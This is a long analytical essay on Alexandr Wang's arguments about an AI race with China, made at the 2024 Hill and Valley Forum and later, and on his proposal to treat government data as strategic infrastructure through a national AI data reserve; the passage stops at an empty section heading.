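# Alexandr Wang at the Hill and Valley Forum on the AI race with China

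## What Wang said at the Hill and Valley Forum, and in which year

Alexandr Wang, the American technology executive who founded the data company Scale AI, argued on a panel at the 2024 Hill and Valley Forum that the United States is in an AI race with China and must move faster. The forum is a yearly Washington meeting of technology executives, investors and lawmakers on technology and national security. The organisers posted the video of the panel on 11 May 2024 and the audio four days later.

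The recording is easy to misdate because it came out twice. On 27 April 2025, three days before that year's forum, the technology podcast Moment of Zen reissued it as *US-China AI Race, with Anthropic, ScaleAI, & AI Fund Founders* (2025). The episode notes advertise the coming forum, but they also give the year of the recording and state that the conversation predates "the DeepSeek breakthrough". DeepSeek is the Chinese company whose R1 model came close to the best American systems in January 2025. Wang's remarks about Chinese models were therefore not a response to DeepSeek, though anyone who first heard them in late April 2025 could have taken them for one.

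Wang started Scale AI in 2016 as a 19-year-old student at MIT, according to *Scale AI's Alexandr Wang on Securing U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), an event announcement from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank. The company began in data labelling, in which people mark, write or grade the examples an AI model learns from. By the spring of 2025 it was valued at nearly $14 billion and had hundreds of customers, including leading AI laboratories, multinational companies and governments. It also worked with the Department of Defense and with the AI Safety Institute, a federal body for testing AI models. Wang ran the company until June 2025, when he left for Meta.

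Wang was selling to both the companies in the race and the government he was urging to speed up. Much of what he recommended in Washington, including the national AI data reserve he proposed to Congress, would have enlarged the market for Scale AI's services. His recommendations may still be right, but this interest is a reason to look for support from people with less to gain.

The forum's founders, Jacob Helberg, Delian Asparouhov and Christian Garrett, have interests too. Helberg advised Palantir, which sells data software to the military and intelligence agencies, and by spring 2025 he was a nominee for a senior State Department post. Asparouhov is a partner at the venture firm Founders Fund and co-founded the space company Varda. Garrett is a partner at the investment firm 137 Ventures.

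The Hill and Valley Forum began as private meetings between Silicon Valley and Congress and quickly grew into a public event. Its organizers still called it a "private bipartisan community" in 2024, but by then they were putting its sessions online. The Washington Times (2025) expected hundreds of people at the Capitol for the 2025 edition. Renbarger (2025) wrote in *In Washington, Silicon Valley's Iconoclasts Cheer an America-First Consensus* that it was the largest of the four so far. Helberg opened it by telling the audience, "We've made the 2021 counter-culture the 2025 mainstream culture".

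### The evidence about 2025

There is no known record of Wang speaking at the forum of 30 April 2025. *The Hill & Valley Forum Podcast* has the fullest list of sessions. Its hosts, Helberg, Asparouhov and Garrett, released 23 recordings from that day, from the opening remarks to a closing address by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Wang's name does not appear in any of the titles or descriptions, or among the headliners they list for the year, who include Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia, Alex Karp of Palantir and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The notes to several of the 2024 episodes single out Wang and Karp as the technology chief executives who attended, so the hosts would have had good reason to advertise Wang if he had spoken again in 2025.

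Press coverage supports the same conclusion. The Washington Times previewed the event and named speakers and companies, but did not mention Wang or Scale AI. Renbarger does not name him, and neither does Confino (2025) in *Inside Washington's tech summit, Silicon Valley's elite gently make the case*, a Fortune report on the day's discussions.

Wang may still have attended. The podcast may not cover the whole programme, since The Washington Times listed Senator Jim Banks among the expected speakers but no episode bears his name. Wang could also have sat in the audience, and he had an engagement in Washington the next day.

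The forum's website is little help either way. Wang does not appear in its gallery of past speakers and attendees, but neither do Clark, Andrew Ng or Senator Cory Booker, who all shared the stage with him in 2024. The same page also lists three session titles under 2024 that belong to recordings from 2025.

### The 2024 panel

Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, moderated the session. Wang spoke alongside Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, and Ng, a machine-learning researcher who runs the investment firm AI Fund. They talked for about 20 minutes. The podcast The Cognitive Revolution carried the session in its episode *Implications of AI on the Global Balance of Power*, which has a full transcript.

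The speaker labels at the start of the transcript appear to be wrong. Booker opened by asking whether fears about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the general abilities of a human mind, were overblown. In the first answer, labelled as Ng's, the speaker said there was "some truth to the fear" and praised the new government AI safety institutes in the United States and Britain, and those planned in Japan and Korea, for working out when a model deserves concern. Two minutes later, a speaker also labelled Ng accused companies that had spent billions on their own models of attacking open source on safety grounds that "keep on shifting", from AI takeover to bioweapons to cyberattacks. He wanted governments to regulate applications of the technology rather than the technology itself.

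The two speeches do not sound like the same man. The second matches everything Ng said later in the session. The first would suit Wang, whose company worked with the American institute and who has no labelled turn in the first eight minutes of the discussion. The next speaker says he is adding to what "Andrew" said, which is evidence against this. Wang still most likely spoke first, in which case he began the session by backing government testing of AI models, but only the recording can confirm who spoke. The labels from Wang's first marked turn onwards do not have this problem.

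A speech labelled as Clark's came between those two. The speaker compared AI to electricity and warned against regulating everything that plugs into a socket, but asked for product-safety standards and a testing regime. The reply extended the comparison, likening safety regulation of model developers to asking solar panel makers to guarantee that their electrons would be safe in every home appliance.

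Booker then asked for examples of good and bad regulation. He said he had seen the aviation regulator hold up commercial drones, but had also come to think that social media needed rules. Clark wanted tests to keep companies from releasing systems that could help a hostile group do harm, and thought existing law and agencies could handle most of the rest. Ng objected to the word "dual-use", which describes technology with both civilian and military uses. He argued that it fits rockets because a government can contain the military side of rocketry without hurting much else. He preferred "multi-use" for AI because it has so many civilian uses.

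When Booker pressed for the regulation the country "desperately" needed, Wang said he worried instead that the armed forces and intelligence agencies would use AI too little. Clark agreed that failing to use it was the greatest risk but added, as Wang had not, that officials should measure closely whether the technology works, fix it where it fails, and consider further regulation if it keeps failing. Booker said he had expected them to propose limits. Ng answered that a runner can win a race by tripping the other runner or by running faster, and that the United States should mostly run faster, through education, computing infrastructure and better government budgeting. He also feared that heavy regulation at home would push other countries towards foreign suppliers, whose models might give different answers about democracy.

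About halfway through, Booker turned directly to competition with China. He cited a suggestion by the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, that China was unlikely to produce major new advances in AI. "Strong disagree," Wang replied. He pointed to the quality of Chinese open models and gave three reasons to move quickly, which he called a "triple whammy". Moment of Zen credits that phrase to the panellists together, but only Wang uses it in the transcript.

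Clark and Ng both supported Wang's factual claims with their own evidence. Clark said Chinese researchers were finding ways to train models across scattered computers and to make training more efficient, partly in response to American export controls on chips. He said it would be "chronically stupid" to underestimate their inventiveness. Ng said he saw probably as many innovations in AI agents (systems that work through a task in repeated steps, such as outlining, drafting and criticising an essay) from Tsinghua University in Beijing as from many American universities. Clark also proposed that the government open its supercomputers to start-ups and academics so that the large AI companies would face more competition.

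Booker next raised the huge sums that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were investing in AI. Clark took this as a reason to build at home and joked that the path to AGI apparently ran through American permitting reform. Wang thought that the Gulf states and others would build giant data centres whatever Washington did. He wanted to bring as much of that capacity as possible into line with American values and "our system", as the country had done with the internet and telecommunications. Ng was the least troubled of the three, and said that other countries got electricity after Edison and the world grew richer.

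Booker's final question was what 2055 might bring. Clark predicted a personal tutor for everyone, and Ng predicted a staff of cheap artificial specialists, of the kind only the rich can afford now. Wang said "So we'll live in the Jetsons," because he expected scientific breakthroughs to slowly make science fiction real.

When he introduced the recording, Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, questioned whether a race was the right way to think about AI, which nobody on the stage had done. He shared the panel's high opinion of Chinese research, but the conversation left him "a bit uneasy". He felt that the speakers discussed AI too much in terms of competition between nations, and he feared that habitual us-versus-them thinking would lead to bad decisions.

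### What others said about China in April 2025

By the 2025 forum, positions close to Wang's had become common. According to a summary by Helberg and colleagues, Josh Kushner, founder of the investment firm Thrive Capital, urged Washington to treat the competition as a crisis even though America was ahead, and to secure the country's supply of talent, computing power and energy. Huang spoke mainly about "AI factories" that turn electricity into computation, but also discussed what the United States had to do to win. The investor Vinod Khosla argued that AI treaties with China could not work because neither side could verify them. He wanted American companies to release open models one generation behind their best, and OpenAI's Kevin Weil described such a plan. Renbarger quotes Weil as saying, "I don't want the best open weights model to be a Chinese model," referring to models whose trained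 parameters anyone can download and run.

Nobody had mentioned DeepSeek on Wang's panel, but it was now a topic in at least three sessions. Clark returned for one of them, with the Republican senator Mike Rounds and the investor Ravi Mhatre. They discussed China's abilities, export controls, open models, energy supply and how to balance speed with security controls. Renbarger had the impression that the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic now backed much of the America-first programme and had stopped even professing concern for AI safety. That seems too strong for Clark's session, since the hosts' description gives controls as much weight as acceleration.

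Skilled immigration was the one recurring proposal that conflicted with the politics of the time. Confino heard it from Kushner, Khosla and Rounds, and more pointedly from the investor Josh Wolfe, who hoped for a "brain drain" from China. Qasar Younis, who runs the vehicle-software company Applied Intuition, wanted to recruit people with doctorates from China and Russia while screening for spies, a concern for him because his company works for the Pentagon. The Trump administration was then stripping some international students of their legal status. Most speakers avoided the subject, but the Democratic senator Jack Reed said that threatening people over immigration would reduce the country's talent and its capacity to innovate.

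The best records of Wang's views in spring 2025 come from two appearances, one before the forum and one after. On 9 April he testified to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. On 1 May, the day after the forum, he held a public conversation at CSIS with Gregory Allen, director of the think tank's Wadhwani AI Center, and took audience questions. The announced subjects included competition with China, international AI governance and the new administration's approach to regulation. He had far more room to speak at both events than on the 2024 panel, where he spoke four times, according to the transcript.

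## Wang's argument that the United States is in an AI race with China

"AI race" can mean at least three different contests, which Martin Chorzempa, a senior fellow at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, distinguished on the Hoover Institution podcast episode *The US-China AI Race* (2026). The first is over frontier capabilities, where companies try to build the best models. The second is over domestic diffusion, or how widely a country's own businesses and government use AI. The third is over international diffusion, or whose AI other countries use. A country can lead in one contest and trail in another, and the same policy can help in one and hurt in another. For example, a ban on selling American chips to China makes frontier models harder to build there, but it also sends customers to Huawei, the Chinese chip designer.

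Wang touched on all three within about eleven minutes on the 2024 panel, without separating them. He was talking about frontier capabilities when he praised Chinese open models, and about domestic diffusion when he complained that the armed forces used AI too little. He was talking about international diffusion when he said, of data centres in the Gulf and elsewhere, that as much of the world's AI capacity as possible should accord with American values.

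He defended that last idea more fully at CSIS in May 2025, where he said that exporting American AI would earn money and also export democratic values, because he thought AI was inseparable from its developers' ideology and system of government. The point is weaker for open-weight models, because a government that adopts a Chinese one can retrain it and change at least some of what its makers put in. Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society, said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin* that people had posted about 200,000 modified versions of Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

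### The argument of 2024

Wang's case on the panel has four premises. He gave the first when he rejected the RAND view that Booker cited, and the other three make up his "triple whammy".

1. China can catch up with American technology very fast. Its companies had already built some of the best open-weight models.
2. AI is advancing faster than any other technology of recent decades, in investment as well as in science.
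3. Conflict around the world has increased dramatically within a few years, and nobody can see how it will subside.
4. Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin are nearing the end of their time in power, so they will be more aggressive and take more risks.

He concluded that the United States had to act very quickly. He did not say at what.

Only the first premise is about a race. The others are reasons to think the next few years will be dangerous, and they would have some force even if China had no AI industry. The first premise also doesn't rebut RAND's view, at least as Booker described it. He had said that China was unlikely to produce *major new advances* because the United States was better at letting private companies innovate. A country that imitates well can catch up quickly without producing such advances.

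Clark said that other speakers at the forum had been describing China as a country that copies and follows, and that this was wrong in AI. He expected China to be as creative as the United States and "even more motivated". If he was right, China might one day overtake the United States, which would have to work constantly to keep any lead.

Ng had already described the choice this leaves, between speeding up one's own progress and hindering a rival's. He allowed that a little hindrance might be right in some cases. Export controls on chips are the obvious example. Wang's conclusion seems to call for faster progress, but he didn't explain how to achieve it until eight months later.

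### The "AI war" of 2025

On 21 January 2025, the day after he attended Donald Trump's second inauguration, Wang bought a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post telling the new president that "America must win the AI war". The advertisement pointed to a letter on Scale AI's website, in which Wang wrote that Chinese models had been more than a year behind in 2023 but no longer were, and that China had made powerful advances in the past month alone. DeepSeek had released its V3 model in December and R1 on the day of the inauguration.

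The letter asked Trump for five things:

- The government should move its AI spending towards the pattern of the leading technology companies, which Wang gave as 60 per cent on compute, 30 per cent on data and 10 per cent on algorithms. He said that Washington put roughly 90 per cent into algorithms. It should also outspend China on putting AI to use.
- A task force should review regulations that might hold back an AI workforce.
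- Every federal agency should be ready to use AI by 2027.
- An energy plan, begun within 100 days, should aim for the cheapest electricity in the world.
- Regulators should write rules for particular sectors and uses, and the government should test frontier models and set standards for doing so.

Most of the proposals in Wang's letter are about spreading the use of AI within the United States. More compute and cheaper power would help the companies that build frontier models, but for a letter about a war, it has surprisingly little on how to build better models than China's.

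Wang claimed that the Chinese government spent about ten times as much as the US government on implementing AI. He gave no source, and the comparison leaves out private money, where the United States is strongest. Graylin put total American spending on AI at over a trillion dollars a year, against 50 to 80 billion in China. The two estimates measure different things, but Wang's alone would mislead a reader about which country is spending more.

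In an interview with Albergotti (2025), published in *Scale AI CEO to Trump*, Wang said he wanted standards that would prevent major harms, but added, "Safety is not the number one goal. Leadership is the number one goal."

In April, Wang told Congress in his written *Statement by Alexandr Wang* (2025) what the country must do to stay ahead in an "emerging global race for leadership". Three weeks later at CSIS, Gregory Allen asked him what the stakes were. Wang answered that they were economic and military strength. He also added a premise he had not used on the panel, that AI systems that improve quickly will go on improving, so "there might be some winner-take-all sort of dynamic". Without this premise, a lead of a few months has no obvious importance.

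Wang's claim that a lead in AI "might" compound fits poorly with his description, the same day, of DeepSeek and Qwen as "certainly on par with frontier U.S. models" although their makers had much less compute. If a rival with fewer resources can catch up, a lead in models does not seem to compound. Wang could reply that the compounding has not started yet, and his wording allows for that, but then DeepSeek is not evidence of compounding.

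Wang's view of compute had also shifted. In January he told Albergotti it was "undeniable" that a country's computing capacity would be directly related to the strength of its AI. By May he thought Americans had been too quick to assume that whoever wins on compute wins globally, because algorithms and data also matter.

### How close China has come

Wang's 2024 claim about Chinese open models was generous to them when he made it. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, gives a timeline of the most important open-weight releases. The entries before May 2024 are all from the American company Meta or the French company Mistral. DeepSeek's V2 appears in May, the month the forum's organisers posted the panel. A list of landmarks will miss some good models that Wang may have had in mind. But ten of the eleven entries from December 2024 to August 2026 are Chinese,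 so he saw early where things were going.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones by counting back from the day each model's weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. He used an index that puts models from different years on one scale.

| Open-weight model | Country | Weights released | Days behind at release |
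|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | United States | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | China | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | November 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | United States | December 2026 | 175 |

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337. The best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, and an earlier Anthropic model had reached Kimi's level 93 days before. The best American open-weight model was 177 days behind the closed frontier. China therefore leads in open weights by about three months and trails the best closed American models by about the same. Raschka notes that the real gap may be larger because companies may have had stronger unreleased models.

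Wang was right in January 2025 that China's lag had fallen below a year. "On par" was too strong, since R1 had come out more than four months behind, and "neck and neck", the phrase he used that June according to Combs (2025) in *Scale AI's Alexandr Wang says US is trailing China on data*, was also too strong. Scores may also have overstated the abilities of the early Chinese models. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas Kimi K3 and another Chinese model, GLM 5.3, can do many of the coding jobs that earned Anthropic its money.

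The gap in compute is far wider. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest AI data centres. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates from satellite images that it has roughly 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest data centre. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028. Comparing only two sites could mislead, but estimates of chip production also show a large gap. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia.

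These numbers weaken one of Wang's arguments at CSIS. He cited an analysis of a new Huawei system with about twice the computing capability of Nvidia's leading one and five times the power consumption, and called this almost a perfect trade for a country that can build power stations so fast. The trade would be that good if Huawei could make enough of the systems. China has the buildings and the electricity. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count over 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity there against 56 in the United States, a much smaller gap than the one in chips. Cottier and Bye attribute Huawei's lag in chip performance and efficiency to American export controls. The controls have therefore held back China's compute, but so far they have done much less to hold back its models.

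Perhaps the most important open question here is how Chinese companies stay within a few months of American ones on so little compute. Clark would credit their inventiveness. Graylin agrees, citing a Chinese food-delivery company that trained a 1.6-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Huawei chips and ended up a few months behind the American leaders. Hyams (2026), in *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism*, gives much of the credit to distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Hyams is a former chief executive of the jobs site Indeed and sits on the board of a political group that campaigns for AI guardrails. He infers that Chinese companies move at the pace of American ones and would probably slow down if the Americans did. On Clark's account, an American slowdown would let China pass. Both explanations are probably partly true, but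 nobody in this debate has measured how much each contributes.

### The other premises

Wang's premise about the speed of AI progress has held up best. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the length of task models can complete doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. Wang recalled at CSIS that he and other researchers used to guess that AI would take thirty to fifty years to beat the best competitive programmers and mathematicians, but it took less than ten.

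Wang gave no figures for the rise in world conflict, but few people in the spring of 2024 would have disputed it, given the wars in Ukraine and Gaza. It is less clear what the rise implies about China, since China was fighting in neither war.

The premise about ageing leaders is the weakest. Wang offered no evidence that rulers grow bolder as they age, and one could as easily expect them to protect what they have. Xi's public statements on AI have also been cautious. When he and Trump met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Xi asked for coordination on safety and Trump opposed global rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). But summit speeches are weak evidence of a leader's intentions, and Xi could be careful about AI and still reckless about Taiwan.

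### Objections, and Wang's answers

Wang faced a doubtful audience on 23 February 2025 at Web Summit Qatar, a technology conference in Doha. Felix Salmon of Axios, who was interviewing him on stage, asked for a show of hands on whether America must win the AI war. Axios' *Global AI fight* (2025) reported that fewer than half a dozen people agreed and almost everyone else who voted disagreed. *America's AI war* (2025), an openly hostile account from the Turkish state broadcaster TRT World, reported two hands in favour.

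Wang replied that nearly every country would end up building on either American or Chinese technology, so what mattered was the ideologies "baked into" each. He also conceded that AI should reflect cultural differences between countries, and said Scale AI worked on this. Salmon then brought up Edward Snowden, whose 2013 leaks exposed mass surveillance by American intelligence, and asked whether a country in the Middle East, Europe or Africa had any good option. According to TRT World, Wang answered that American technology was better and closer to the value of free speech.

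That does little to reassure a buyer who worries about spying. Talk of an American victory did not appeal to the people asked for a show of hands, and they were the sort the United States would have to win over in the contest for international diffusion. Their response doesn't establish whether Wang is right about China. Qatar's government seems to have minded such talk less, since it signed a five-year agreement with Scale AI the same day.

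A second objection is that the race is a sales pitch. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* opens with Wang's advertisement and traces how technology companies have invoked China since 2017 to win contracts and fend off regulation. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, calls it an open secret in Washington that one can get anything done by attaching the word "China" to it. Some who tell the story do believe it, according to the article. Scale AI certainly stood to gain, and Wang closed his letter by offering its services. But that motive does not make his argument wrong, and Albergotti thought it a "huge mistake" to dismiss Wang's proposals as self-interested hype. Wang remarked at CSIS that people had thought his views on China hawkish in 2022 and 2023 but that they were now somewhat mainstream. Allen, his interviewer, attributed the change to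 reason winning out, though critics would attribute it to lobbying. Since the change in opinion alone cannot settle which it was, the figures on Chinese models are better evidence for Wang's argument.

The strongest objection is that China is running a different race. Its AI+ Initiative, the main statement of its national strategy, is a plan for spreading AI through industry, and according to Transformer it does not mention artificial general intelligence. In the five-year plan of March 2026, the government promises only to "explore development paths" towards general AI, and it has made no concerted effort to gather the country's compute in one place, as a state project to build such a system would require. Graylin says China aims for 70 per cent of industry to use AI within four or five years.

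In Doha and at CSIS, Wang cited the plans that Beijing published from 2017 onwards, which he read as a strategy to leapfrog the West, and he placed DeepSeek and Qwen on a "smooth continuum" with them. Graylin disagrees about DeepSeek. He says it grew out of a hedge fund that had bought chips for trading and could no longer use them after Xi restricted the practice, and that the government neither knew nor cared about it until its models became famous. If he is right, Wang mistook a partly accidental development for part of a plan. Wang would still be right that China has one of the strongest AI industries in the world, and rivals can compete hard even if nobody planned it.

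These analysts think China is concentrating on domestic diffusion, but even there its lead is uncertain. Chorzempa argues that China may not be as far ahead in adoption as many people assume.

### Whether urgency rules out agreements

Nathan Labenz expressed unease about the 2024 panel in his introduction for The Cognitive Revolution. He did not want to live in Xi's China, but he wanted the United States to lead by seeking collaboration with all nations, and to base its decisions about AI on the systems' practical value and a sober analysis of their risks. He thought that if Americans needed an outsider to worry about, it should be AI systems rather than the Chinese. He recorded the introduction after the event, so Wang had no chance to respond.

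Labenz called himself a dreamer, but Wang's premises lend him some support. If AI is moving very fast in a world of rising conflict and reckless leaders, a misjudgement becomes more likely, which is as good a reason to set up a direct line to Beijing as to hurry. Wang's case for speed alone also requires that the winner takes all or that China would not keep an agreement. He only suggested the first. Khosla argued for something like the second at the 2025 forum, when he said that neither side could verify a treaty.

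Graylin rejects the common claim that China would race ahead if the United States slowed down. He points out that Chinese regulators must certify models before release and had checked 700 or 800 of them, yet the country's AI industry had kept up. This is good evidence that regulation need not cripple an industry, but weaker evidence that China would hold back at the frontier, because the checks also cover a model's political messaging.

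The two governments have since tried some cooperation. In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Before the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would share methods for testing advanced models and set up a direct channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Afterwards he said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

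Khosla's objection applies mainly to the promise about military decisions, which would be very hard to check. Each country gains from the first two measures, a warning or a better test, whether or not it can inspect the other's laboratories. None of the three measures limits what either country may build. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

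The rivalry continued throughout. The journalist Michelle Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, found the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected new American curbs on chips to strain the truce. So competition has limited cooperation but not prevented it. Wang proposed no agreement with China on the panel or in his letter, but he did ask for government testing of frontier models. At CSIS he backed an international network of institutes to do this testing, chiefly so that the United States could set the world's standards. Sharing test methods with Beijing would be a small addition to that plan.

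## Wang's argument that data is strategic infrastructure

In his testimony to Congress of 9 April 2025 and in talks over the next two months, Wang argued that the country should treat data as a national asset. He did not make this argument at the Hill and Valley Forum. In the transcript of the 2024 panel, he discusses computing power and how little the government uses AI, but not data. He had already told the ChinaTalk newsletter's Schneider in mid-2024, in *Scale's Alex Wang on the US-China AI Race*, that the country needed a "national AI data repository".

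### The three inputs to AI

Wang attributes AI progress to three inputs: compute (processing power), algorithms (the methods that direct it), and data (the material a model learns from). He told Congress that he started a data company because almost everyone was working on compute and algorithms when he was a student. At CSIS, he said that OpenAI's early language models, up to GPT-3, had improved because the company used more data and compute with the same algorithm.

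"Data" covers several different things, and much of the argument depends on which of them Wang means:

- Web text is the bulk material of pre-training, the first phase, in which a model learns from more or less the whole internet.
- Expert-written examples show a model how a specialist would do a task. Developers use them in post-training, the second phase, which turns a knowledgeable model into a useful one.
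- Graded answers are a model's own attempts with a person's judgement attached. Developers use them to train the model towards the answers people rated highly.
- Government records include satellite images, medical research, weather readings and repair logs. Officials collected most of them for other purposes.

Wang told Schneider that nearly all progress since OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 had come from post-training, and that developers lacked expert data. They can get a financial analyst's spreadsheets, he said, but nobody has recorded the thinking behind them.

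### Whether data qualifies

To count as strategic infrastructure, data would have to be scarce, slow to build, useful to many people at once, and worth public money because private buyers would not fund enough of it.

Some data is scarce. Wang uses the term "data wall" to describe the problem that developers have used almost all the text on the internet, and people add to it slowly. *The People's Republic of Data* (2026), a staff brief from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, agrees that the leading developers have largely exhausted the open web. It expects the remaining advantage to come from records inside firms and institutions and from data that machines and sensors produce. Web text gives nobody an edge because every serious developer already has it.

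Expert data is slow to build, but it is much easier to copy than a power station. Schneider raised this with Wang and added that Chinese made up less than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's training data, yet the system was almost as capable in Chinese as in English. Wang accepted that theft could wipe out an American lead, and said that the same was true of the models. His talk at CSIS suggests a better answer, because he argued there that winning on data depends on feedback loops, in which people use a system, its developers learn where it fails, and the improved system attracts more use. Someone who stole the existing data would not get the new data that this process produces. But that advantage comes from using AI widely, not from having a store of old records.

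Data is easier to share than oil, which Wang has compared it to. He told Congress that data was AI's "oil, gas, wind, solar all wrapped into one", and in June 2025 he suggested that the country think of it as it does petroleum, Combs reported. Oil is used up when it is burned, but many teams can train on the same file. However, datasets are less interchangeable than barrels of oil. Data about helicopter pumps, for example, would not help a tax inspector. Common storage and formats could serve the whole government, but most individual datasets would be useful to only a few offices.

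The case for public money depends mostly on the kind of data. Companies already buy expert examples and graded answers. Scale AI's marketplace paid its contributors nearly $500 million in 2024, according to Wang's testimony. But no company can clean and release the government's own records, so if those are worth having, the government must pay for the work. Wang's argument is therefore stronger for government records than for expert data, which he says drove most of the recent progress.

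### The national AI data reserve

The reserve Wang proposed to Congress would be a "centralized data hub" for all the government's AI programmes, holding "all relevant government data" and letting agencies share it. He also wanted the government to put all its data into a form that AI systems can use, build common infrastructure so that each agency could draw on the reserve, and keep paying for additions. He said Congress should consider tax credits or partnerships to encourage private companies to build up data as well. He also said the Defense Department was already working on its own version, and in June he added that national security data should come first.

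The 2025 reserve would mostly gather data the government already has, while the plan Wang had described to Schneider a year earlier would have produced new expert data. Under the earlier plan, Americans with doctorates would volunteer their expertise, and the leading laboratories and the universities would use the resulting data. If very powerful AI seemed close, the government might draft some of the contributors.

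Wang left the most contentious choices open, including whether companies could train models on the data reserve. He complained that nearly all government data was unavailable "to improve our AI systems", which sounds like an offer to those companies, but the users he described were government agencies. Letting companies train on the reserve would benefit them far more than agency use alone, and would give citizens more to fear. He also did not say which agency would run the reserve, what its budget would be, which records were "relevant", or what would happen to tax, health and classified files.

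A made-up example gives an idea of the work involved. Suppose the Army wanted to add its helicopter maintenance records.

1. The raw file contains a mechanic's note, "hyd pump noisy, replaced", beside a date and an aircraft number. Another base uses a different abbreviation for the same repair, and a third has only scanned paper.
2. Staff turn the scans into text, give identical repairs the same code and remove the mechanics' names. They hold back any entry that would reveal where a unit was deployed.
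3. They join each note to the aircraft's flight hours and sensor readings, which show that this pump had run for 1,140 hours and had vibrated unusually for the last 30.
4. A program labels every earlier reading according to whether the pump failed within the next 50 hours. Where the records are unclear, an experienced mechanic decides and writes down why.
5. The team trains a model on all but the latest year of records, then checks whether it predicts the failures in that year.

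The result might keep more helicopters flying, and the Army could not buy it anywhere else, but it would do almost nothing to help an American chatbot beat a Chinese one. Most of the labour is in steps 2 to 4, which are the kind of work Scale AI sells.

### The evidence that China leads on data

In April 2025 Wang told Congress that China led on data, the United States led on compute, and the two were tied on algorithms. He called the race as a whole "neck-and-neck". Combs reported that Wang said the same about the overall race in June, but in the sentence Combs quotes in full, Wang applied the phrase only to algorithms.

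Wang supported his argument with a list of Chinese government programmes: vouchers and tax breaks for data work, the opening of public data, and seven cities chosen as bases for data labelling. The programmes are real. *Implementation Opinions of the National Development and Reform Commission and Other Ministries* (2025), a policy from China's economic planning agency, endorses vouchers, tax incentives and labelling bases, and sets a target of more than 20 per cent annual growth for the labelling industry. *China builds around 120,000 high-quality datasets* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, reports that the seven cities now employ about 140,000 people in labelling. MLex's *China to expand data-labeling pilots to 32 more cities* (2026) reports that the government is adding 32 more.

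Wang's spending figure is plausible but harder to confirm. He said that China spent "billions per year" on AI-ready data alone, and his only source was Scale AI's own analysis of public materials. The NDRC policy gives no total. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission cites estimates of more than 200 billion yuan a year (about $30 billion) for China's entire data market, but those estimates cover trade in all kinds of data and don't measure state spending.

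It is also doubtful how much China gets for the money. According to official figures from Xinhua, the country had 1,565 petabytes (about 1.6 billion gigabytes) of "high-quality" datasets in June 2026, over 60 per cent more than three months before. A good deal of that growth was probably existing data that officials had newly counted. The commission's staff found that datasets on China's state-run exchanges were often duplicates or of low quality, and that 85 per cent of the data on open government platforms was incomplete as of 2023. The big private technology companies are reluctant to share their data. In June 2026 the government stopped approving new securities backed by data, partly because local authorities were using them to get round limits on debt. The commission exists to warn Congress about China and has little reason to play down Chinese successes, which makes its doubts more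 credible.

The commission does take seriously one Chinese advantage, which is that China has more factories and warehouses full of robots to learn from. These generate data about the physical world that nobody can collect from the web. A Chinese plan for industrial datasets, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a "data flywheel" in which applications guide data collection and the data improves the models. Wang described a very similar feedback loop at CSIS.

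China has a national policy for data, while the United States, as the commission wrote in August 2026, has made "no comparable national decision". Wang's list of programmes does not show whether China has better training data. In mid-2024 he expected the United States to hold a "fundamental advantage" in expert data as long as it kept attracting the best people. Nothing he cited in 2025 shows that it had lost that advantage.

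Wang has consistently said that the United States leads in military data. In July 2023 he told a House panel that the armed forces produced 22 terabytes a day, which could give the country an "insurmountable data advantage" in military AI, according to Fox News (2023). Scale AI later confirmed to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* that the figure was wrong. It came from a mistaken 2017 article and covered only the Air Force's intelligence and surveillance systems. The true total was probably much higher, so the error did not weaken his argument, but it is a reason to check his numbers. In June 2025 he still said that the United States had "much more" military data than China, but he complained that it was too fragmented to use.

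### Objections to the reserve

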